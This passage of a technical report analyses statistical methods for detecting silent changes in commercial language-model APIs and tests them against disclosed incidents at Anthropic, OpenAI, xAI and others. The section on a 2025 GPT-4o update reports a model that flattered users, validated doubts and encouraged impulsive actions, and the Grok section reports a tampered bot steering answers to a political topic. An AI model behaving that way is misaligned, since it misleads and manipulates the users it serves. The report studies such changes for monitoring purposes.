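The percentages in the table suggest a sharper cutoff between detectable and undetectable differences than an observer should expect. The researchers built each mixture by replacing a few texts in the previous one, and the mixtures they compared seem to share most of the remaining texts. For two pairs that differed by 1 point, the p-values were 1.000 and 0.995, which would be very unlikely with separate samples. With new texts each time, random variation would cause the test to sometimes miss a 3-point difference and sometimes detect a smaller one. The ranking of the scores should still hold.

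Depending on what the API returns, the choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of score. With log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens and found that the longest improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest. With text at temperature zero, detection depends almost entirely on the prompt, because most prompts always give the same first token and a small change to the model affects only border inputs.

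The choice of test also matters. On 4-bit quantized Gemma, average power was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.02 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, although both used the same scores. The rank test compares each response with others to the same prompt, which removes differences between prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test pools scores across prompts, so those differences remain as noise. It was also far too conservative, with a false-alarm rate close to zero when the researchers ran the same model on different hardware. The choice of test hardly mattered for large changes, such as adding one of the hidden system prompts to Gemma, where average power was 0.89 for the rank test and 0.87 for the pooled test.

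An observer using a break test should therefore choose the score first. An unknown change date and a daily correlation of 0.5 together increase the data needed about 5.5-fold, far less than the thousandfold difference in cost between log probability tracking and Model Equality Testing.

Suppose an observer sends each of five border inputs three times a day and records their average total variation distance from the reference. If the model does not change, this score averages 0.25, with a day-to-day standard deviation of about 0.065, assuming independent answers. If an update breaks all five ties, the score rises to 0.5, and the rule based on identical answers raises an alarm the same day. A Bai–Perron break test on a 90-day series would need about four days to detect the change, because trimming forces it to group the new scores with old ones.

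If the update breaks only one tie, the score rises by 0.05. The daily rule then has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each day, not far above its false-alarm rate of 1.6%. But if the change happens after day 60 and lasts, the F statistic at the end of the 90 days is about 12, and the break test has roughly a 70% chance of flagging it.

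## Monitoring of live commercial APIs

Only the provider of a commercial API knows when the model changed. An outside observer can count alarms but usually cannot tell which are false or how many changes went unnoticed. Even when the model is known to have changed, it may be unclear what the change means, as an early comparison of two versions of GPT-4 showed.

### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots, so this was not a silent update. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

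In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. They distinguish capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. In most cases, neither version had checked for divisors.

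Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own, which gave the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. Their breakdown shows how much the result depends on the mix of numbers:

| Numbers tested | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Half primes, as in the study | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% primes, as among all numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73.4% | 89.1% |
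| 23.6% primes | 76.8% | 76.8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. The same change in the model looks like a collapse, an improvement or no change, depending on which prompts are in the fixed set.

The choice of composites also affects the score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that labeled numbers ending in 5 or an even digit as composite, and all others as prime, would score about 67% on these composites, close to the March version's 70.4%.

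The programming result depended on the scoring. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the testing website rejected it. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the pass rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version. With only 50 problems, that difference could be chance (p is about 0.065 if the two sets of answers are independent).

A break in accuracy therefore shows that the answers to those prompts changed, but not that the model got better or worse. Some scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on which answer is right. The share of numbers GPT-4 called composite rose from 36% to 99%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Both scores would have moved in the same direction with any mix of primes and composites. An observer who stores the full outputs can calculate such scores after an alarm.

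### Log probabilities from 189 endpoints

In their log probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint monitored for one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
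| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Each hour, the monitoring program compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them and calculated S, the average absolute change in the tokens' log probabilities. It reported a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, calculated over 100 samples. It did not use the permutation test from the laboratory experiments to raise alarms.

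A threshold of twelve standard deviations would almost never produce a false alarm if S followed a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the best general guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of such a value to 1/(1 + 12²), or 0.7%. Over about 375,000 hourly checks, that allows about 2,600 false alarms. The real number is probably far smaller, but the rule has no known false-alarm rate. Consecutive values of S also share almost all of their samples, so 100 of them contain much less information about ordinary variation than 100 independent values would.

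The absolute threshold makes the rule insensitive to small changes. For S to exceed 1.0, the tokens' probabilities must typically change by a factor of about 2.7. A lasting shift of 0.5 in the log probabilities would never raise an alarm. Neither would a shift of 2.0 that a provider rolled out evenly over ten days, because neighbouring days would differ by only 0.2. The method's ability to detect a single fine-tuning step in the laboratory therefore doesn't carry over to these field results.

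The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore reports no confirmed cause for any of the 37.

The 37 changes are also not all separate events, since two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. One change on Chutes replaced the tokens but left their probabilities the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

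Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, so the rates are more informative than the counts. The counts are consistent with the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure being the closed ones. If they were, closed models had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, and open-weight models had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1.

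The absence of suspected changes at OpenAI is unlikely to be due to chance. At the average rate of the other providers, its 19 endpoints would have had about seven, and the probability of none would be less than 0.1% if changes were independent. They may not be, because one infrastructure update can affect many endpoints at once. The result also covers only these months and only changes large enough to trigger the rule. Facchini's evidence of a change in gpt-4.1 comes from comparing September 2025 with a year later.

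Live monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter if they asked for fewer than 16 output tokens. A program that asked for one token through OpenRouter would have stopped working, though OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests.

### Border inputs on 53 endpoints

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT, which tracks responses to "border inputs", prompts whose two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. They found at least one border input on 53 of the 93 endpoints they searched, then sent each one three times a day for 23 days. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a later search of 131 endpoints, they found border inputs on 78%, so the method still cannot cover every endpoint.

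A change counted as persistent if the average distance from the reference answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints had such a change. Like the trimming in a Bai–Perron test, this rule excludes changes near the ends of the period, here the first and last four days, each about 17% of the total.

Random variation is very unlikely to explain a distance above 0.5 on four days in a row, because three answers to an evenly tied prompt differ from the reference by only 0.25 on average when nothing has changed. But the rule probably misses many real changes. An update that breaks an even tie raises the distance only to about 0.5, slightly above if the winning token was the less common one in the reference sample and slightly below if it was the more common one. If winners are random, the rule would miss about half of the updates that break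 every tie but introduce no new tokens. Replacing the whole model usually introduces new tokens, which push the distance towards 1.

One of the eight was such a replacement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model, according to its public changelog. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls this change silent despite the public announcement, because customers who kept using the old name received the new model. Two other changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may be related to Together AI's redirection of the same model, announced on 23 January. The evidence for these two is weaker because the changelog belongs to a different company.

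### One model at different hosts

Several companies may serve the same open-weight model, so an observer can compare their endpoints. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used Stability Monitor to follow Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several hosts. The system detected no changes on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every new fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event.

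Stability Monitor reuses one baseline, which can cause false alarms. If that were the main cause of the events at DeepInfra, Moonshot's endpoint, a rough control, should have had some too. It had none, so something about DeepInfra's outputs was probably different.

Still, dozens of change events need not mean dozens of updates. Suppose a host divides requests between two groups of servers that give slightly different answers, and all 800 requests in a fingerprint go to whichever group is less busy. Fingerprints then alternate between two distributions. Each alarm makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline, and the next fingerprint from the other group triggers another alarm. A Bai–Perron test on a long series from this endpoint would probably treat the alternation as noise and report no break. Stability Monitor's alarms and the test's result would both be correct, because the answers kept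 changing but no change lasted. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that ongoing variation can make it hard to distinguish a change event from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it would have been wrong to infer that the weights had changed.

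The system also measures how far each host's outputs are from the pooled outputs of the others. If only one host's outputs move away from the rest, the cause is probably how that host serves the model. This comparison is not possible for a closed model that only one company offers.

### Daily and weekly cycles

If server load affects quality, scores should vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such cycles in a fixed snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632, with no trend over time.

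In a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into waves of different frequencies, six frequencies had significantly more power than in a randomly shuffled series. Some were close to the frequencies expected from a daily rhythm that varies over the week. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to these cycles and suggest that providers may cut quality to cope with heavy load.

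Their figures are also consistent with no cycle at all. The analysis covered 87 frequencies and applied a 5% threshold to each one separately, so about four should pass by chance. Sampling noise also accounts for nearly all of the variance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the average of ten independent answers should have a variance of

0.260² / 10 = 0.0068

The reported power of the six waves and their 20% share imply a total variance of 0.0069. For cycles to produce a fifth of the variance, the total would have to be about 0.0082. A smaller cycle may still exist, but this study is weak evidence for one.

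*Agents of Discovery* (2025) found similar results in a shorter test, which ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because the servers were less busy, but average performance stayed fairly stable.

Regular cycles would have little effect on a break test. A weekly cycle of the size Tschisgale and Wulff report, about 0.016 in either direction, would shift a six-week average by less than 0.001. Observers can also avoid daily cycles by checking at the same hour each day, or by comparing full days, as in the log probability study. Slow, irregular variation is a bigger problem, and three months of data on one question cannot rule it out for other endpoints.

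### Public trackers

Several websites now test commercial models every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tests 16 models, most of them daily, on about 100 pass-or-fail questions. In the second half of August 2026, scores changed from day to day, and models often swapped places in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. The researchers suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

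Chance could easily produce these swaps. The two models averaged 73% and 72%. With about 100 independent answers each, the difference between their daily scores would have a standard deviation of up to about 6 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, whose scores fluctuated most, answered only the 35 text questions because they cannot read images, and scores based on fewer questions are noisier. Running the whole set twice on the same day would show how much scores vary when nothing has had time to change.

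Margin Lab's tracker tests Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 50 tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level on one day's tasks, 4.8 points on a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points on 1,400. A 5-point fall would therefore cross the daily threshold only about 11% of the time and the weekly threshold about half the time. In a Hacker News thread, someone who appears to run the tracker said that the daily confidence intervals were not very useful and that a larger sample would be expensive. Running the same tasks through the API would cost $100 to $150 a day, so the tracker uses a $200-a-month subscription.

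In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 says the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code. That matches what users experience, but a fall in the pass rate could come from a change to Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer, instead of the model.

The tracker AI Stupid Level comes closest to a break test. As AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* explains, it tests 25 models in three areas:

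- coding, with seven tasks attempted seven times each, every four hours
- reasoning, with four long sessions a day
- tool use, with nine tasks a day

Each model has a separate detector for each area, based on the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM. Every day the detector adds

running average − today's median score − 0.01

to a total. It raises an alarm when the total is more than 0.30 above its lowest point so far. (For tool use, the threshold is 0.50 on three consecutive days.) Because the detector only adds up falls, it never flags an improvement.

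If scores run from 0 to 1 and noise is ignored, a lasting 5-point (0.05) fall after 90 stable days would raise an alarm in 8 days, and a 2-point fall would raise one in 54. A 1-point fall would never raise one, because the 0.01 tolerance cancels it. New detectors are less sensitive because the site activates them after only ten days, when the running average falls almost as quickly as the scores do. At that stage, a detector takes 16 days to flag a 5-point fall and may never flag a 4-point fall.

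The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how much the daily medians vary. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, a coding or reasoning detector would give a false alarm about once in 21 years. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would give one about every six months. The site's 50 such detectors together would then give one every three or four days. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* warns about this build-up of false alarms.

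AI Stupid Level chose its thresholds by trying them on its past scores, and it publishes measured false-alarm rates. On 8 November 2026, none of its 75 detectors had an alarm. That is evidence against large, lasting declines on these tasks since each detector last restarted, but not against improvements or smaller declines. The site also runs two short probes every hour to detect sudden failures. When the site inserted an artificial drop from 100 to 50 points into past data, the probes detected it all 22 times, with a median delay of four hours. The company sells a service that routes requests away from models with open alarms, so it has a commercial interest in the detectors.

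### Has anyone run a Bai–Perron test on an API?

No published study appears to apply a Bai–Perron or sup-F test to outputs from a commercial AI API. The closest, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), used a Bai–Perron procedure to look for breaks in US unemployment risk among occupations with different exposure to language models.

Tschisgale and Wulff's data would be good for trying such a test on an API because they have published the full series, which covers 88 days with about 80 answers each. If answers are independent, a daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.029, so a sup-F test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a lasting change of 0.023 in the middle of the series. The published trend test could already detect many such changes. It could miss a change that the provider later reversed, but a test for two breaks is designed for that pattern.

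These data would also help check for false alarms. The log probability study raised no alarm on the same snapshot between June and December 2025, so a large change during those three months is unlikely. If a break test found several breaks, mishandled serial dependence would be the first thing to suspect. The series could also be used to estimate the correlation between days, which was only assumed in the earlier worked examples.

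The log probability series would be a more demanding application. Chauvin and colleagues have published their code, so another observer could collect similar data. Suppose a token's log probability falls by 0.1 after day 60 of 120, and its daily average normally has a standard deviation of 0.05. The field rule would never flag a shift that small, but the F statistic would be about 120, above the threshold of 8.68. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive daily averages, it would be about 13. A break test would also give a confidence interval for the date and, if its assumptions hold, a false-alarm rate that is approximately correct in large samples.

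An observer would still have to choose which part of the series counts as normal. Casini and Perron describe a solution to a similar problem in economics, where forecasters want to know whether their model's errors have increased. Their solution, the double sup-Wald test, tries many possible end dates for the baseline period, searches for a break after each one, and keeps the largest statistic. Its critical values must account for both searches. Applied to an API, the test would prevent an observer from choosing, even unintentionally, the baseline that makes a change look most convincing.

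Some endpoints may change too often for a standard Bai–Perron test. The log probability study flagged three changes to hermes-4-405b on Nebius between August and October 2025. With 15% trimming, the test could not separate changes less than 14 days apart in 90 days of data.

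## Changes whose causes providers later disclosed

When a provider publishes an account of what went wrong, outsiders learn when and why a service changed, which they can rarely learn from monitoring alone. Nobody appears to have run a break test on outputs from any of the incidents below, so whether one would have raised an alarm has to be calculated.

The calculations all assume that an observer sends 200 fixed prompts a day, spread over 24 hours, and runs the sup-F test for a single break on the latest 90 daily pass rates, with 15% trimming and a threshold of 8.68. The normal pass rate is 80%. If answers and days are independent, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The threshold is for a single run, so daily reruns would need a higher one, which would delay alarms. Providers have published almost nothing about how far quality fell, so the effect sizes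 are assumptions unless the text names a source.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
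| Unlikely tokens appeared in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| The likeliest token sometimes vanished | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

Anthropic misrouted some short requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens of input. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later.

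Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the faults because their results were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load-balancing change.

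A break test on the pass rate would almost certainly have missed the misrouting too. Suppose, as in the earlier example of diluted changes, that misrouted requests passed 70% of the time instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average pass rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take more than 50 years of data on each side of a known break date. Even if the 1.6-point fall at the peak share had lasted from 29 August to 4 September, the F statistic would be only about 1. The pass rate for misrouted requests would have had to drop to about 41% for the test to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm by 4 September.

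The fault might also have missed an observer's account entirely. Anthropic calls its routing "sticky", meaning that after the wrong server answered a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. The postmortem does not specify whether this applied to single conversations or to whole accounts. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If each message had been routed independently, a user who sent 200 messages would have had an 80% chance of at least one misrouting, even at the initial rate of 0.8%. The fault was therefore probably concentrated on a minority of users, unless most users sent very few messages.

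If routing was fixed for each conversation, each of 200 unrelated prompts would have had its own chance of being misrouted, and the calculation above holds. If it was fixed for each account, 84% of observers would have seen no change, even at the peak. The rest would have seen the full 10-point fall, and their test would have had about a 70% chance of raising an alarm by 1 September, the fourth day.

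The misrouting rate also varied by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about one of the observer's prompts every three days. On Google's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or less than one prompt every three years.

The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English prompts, and whether an observer would detect it depends on the score used. Suppose this happened in 1% of answers, compared with one in 10,000 normally. Even if all of those answers failed, the pass rate would fall by only 0.8 points. An observer could instead count answers with characters from an unexpected script and raise an alarm when two or more appear on the same day. This rule would give a false alarm about once in 14 years and would detect the fault within its first two days about 83% of the time. The count works better than a break test, whose large-sample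 thresholds are unreliable for a score that is almost always zero. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The third fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. It should have been imprecise only about unlikely tokens, but with certain batch sizes it could drop the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Border inputs would be poor at detecting this fault because their first token varies anyway. Prompts with only one sensible first token, such as a request to repeat a given word, would work better because a wrong token would stand out.

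Even a strong break in Sonnet 4's scores would not have shown how many faults there were. The second fault began four days before the jump in misrouting, and the test cannot separate breaks less than 14 days apart.

### An update that made GPT-4o more agreeable

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

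OpenAI expected this GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it. The company had already made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since launching it there a year earlier. The new update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. An observer who tracked user satisfaction might therefore have recorded an improvement.

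OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT and does not mention the API, so an API monitor may have had nothing to detect. If the same update had reached an endpoint but left accuracy unchanged, a break test on the pass rate would have had only its usual 5% chance of raising an alarm.

An agreement score could have detected the change. The observer would send 200 prompts in which a user states a false belief or proposes a bad plan, and record how often the model endorses it. If the rate rose from 20% to 35%, F would be about 15 by the end of 27 April, the third full day, with roughly an 83% chance of an alarm. OpenAI recognised the problem the same day.

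Comparing each day's score with the old average would be faster. A 15-point rise is more than five standard deviations for a single day, so even with a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 5% over a year, there would be about a 90% chance of an alarm on 25 April. The break test takes longer because trimming means it must average the new scores with at least 11 days of old ones.

Someone looking back four weeks later would need the two-break version of the test. The one-break F would be only about 5, because normal days would then surround the episode. The two-break test with 5% trimming would give about 24, above its threshold of 8.78.

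### Changes to Grok that lasted hours

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone altered the prompt of its Grok bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours the bot kept raising the subject, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. The change bypassed xAI's code review for prompts, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

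Another change followed on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update accidentally restored old instructions that affected how the bot interpreted users' posts. xAI noticed the bad responses the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. The company's quoted statements do not give the share of requests affected in either incident.

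Both changes affected the bot on X, so an observer of xAI's API would probably have seen neither. If the July change had reached an endpoint, it would have been active for 15 hours of 8 July and affected about 125 of that day's 200 answers. Suppose 10% of those answers went off topic and therefore failed. The day's pass rate would fall by about 5 points, and F would be only about 0.2. An off-topic score would show the change much more clearly. If answers normally go off topic once in 1,000 prompts, the observer would find 12 or 13 such answers on 8 July instead of one every five days.

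An observer who sent all the prompts at the same hour each day would have a two-thirds chance of sending some during a 16-hour fault, but only a one-quarter chance for a six-hour fault. The July instructions concerned how to interpret posts on X, so ordinary questions might not have triggered the fault at all.

xAI later published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. An observer can check those for changes without any statistics, but has to trust that the published text is the one in use.

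### Rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

In early 2026, OpenAI deliberately sent some users of its programming tool Codex to an older model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Most checks initially applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to check single requests later. Some legitimate users were affected and could regain access by verifying their identity.

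In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reported that Codex became much slower and felt very different on the afternoon of 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the model field in the response contained gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. At that time, not every version of Codex showed notices of rerouting.

A monitor that sent 200 harmless prompts from its own account would probably never detect this change. If OpenAI had flagged the account by mistake and GPT-5.2's pass rate were 5 percentage points lower, F would cross the threshold after about seven days, but the model field would have identified the model in the first response.

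OpenAI applied a different safeguard to direct API customers. It said in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that suspicious requests could return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. An observer who discarded failed requests before calculating the pass rate would lose the only sign of the change.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to changes in the product and reports that the API was unaffected:

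| Change | Dates in 2026 | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Users who kept the default, which most did |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sessions that had been idle for more than an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic told users about the first change in the product. It did not publish the share of requests each change affected. It started investigating complaints in early March, but they were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The changes overlapped and affected different groups, so together they looked like inconsistent degradation.

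If Anthropic's account is right, an API monitor should have found no break from these changes. To detect them, the observer would have to send the 200 prompts through Claude Code. The baseline would be about four weeks, because Opus 4.6 had arrived in Claude Code only in February. If the lower effort setting reduced the pass rate by 3 points, F would cross the threshold around 14 March, and the chance of an alarm would reach 80% around 27 March. Users were complaining well before that. With the same drop but only 50 tasks a day, as in Margin Lab's tracker, F would reach about 4 by the time Anthropic reversed the change.

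The bug that deleted old reasoning began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests that ask single questions would have missed it. It then discarded earlier reasoning on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. To detect it, a monitor would have had to start a task, wait more than an hour and then continue it. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests had missed this case, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The bug also caused requests to miss the cache, a store of already processed input that makes repeated calls cheaper. Anthropic thinks this explains reports that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, so token consumption might have been useful to track in such a test.

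The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final answers. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means 3 percentage points, the four days before the reversal give an F statistic of about 1 for the pass rate. Even an observer who knew the date of the change and had a very long baseline would need about 1,400 scores from those four days for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

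Answer length would probably reveal the change sooner. If answers became 20% shorter on average, and individual answer lengths normally have a standard deviation of 60% of the mean, F for length would be about 12 on 18 April, the third day. But Anthropic intended answers to be shorter, so the alarm would not show that coding had become worse.

### Complaints without one clear cause

Users also reported that Codex had got worse around the launch of gpt-5-codex on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated for a week and found no single large fault. Evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the team removed. A bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. If it had affected the same share of the observer's answers, the observer would have counted up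 to three or four answers with unexpected scripts a week, instead of about one every seven weeks.

Part of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a summary. Over time, more sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users also connected more external tools.

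Suppose sessions pass 80% of the time without compaction and 65% with it, and the share with compaction rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 90 days. The average pass rate falls from 78.5% to 74%. A break test on 200 live sessions a day would give an F statistic of about 12 for a split in the middle, although the model is the same throughout. A fixed prompt set would correctly show no change, but it would miss the decline in users' results.

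Tibo reports that the investigation also found that the software behind the API had started adding two extra newlines around the description of the tools available to the model. The team concluded that this did not affect performance. However, it could have shifted the log probabilities for any test prompt that included tools, so a very sensitive monitor might have flagged it.

### Which changes become public

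Nearly all of these incidents became public because users noticed a problem and the provider decided to explain it. Disclosed cases overrepresent changes that accuracy scores miss, because bad updates that a provider's evaluations catch before release never become incidents. They also overrepresent conspicuous changes, because providers usually have nothing to explain if nobody notices an update. The share of these incidents that a break test would catch is therefore not an estimate of the test's power against silent updates in general.

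Providers have less reason to disclose a deliberate cut in quality than an accidental one. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic states that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. An outsider could test whether quality varies with load, but could not learn the company's reasons from the outputs.

Some public notices contain too little information to serve as test cases. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API components. Its first notice did not give the cause or the share of requests affected, and "degraded performance" could mean slow responses or errors rather than worse answers.

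Announced updates would make a less biased set of test cases, because their dates are public whether or not anything went wrong. For example, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that the company was changing the model to be more factually reliable and more focused, while keeping its name. That update was to ChatGPT, so an API test would need similar announcements for API endpoints.

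The calculations above also overstate how well real monitoring would work, because the agreement score and the count of Thai characters were chosen after reading what went wrong. An observer who had tracked five scores from the start would need a threshold of 12.16 for each. The chance of catching the GPT-4o update by its third full day would then fall from about 83% to 66%, assuming agreement was one of the five scores.
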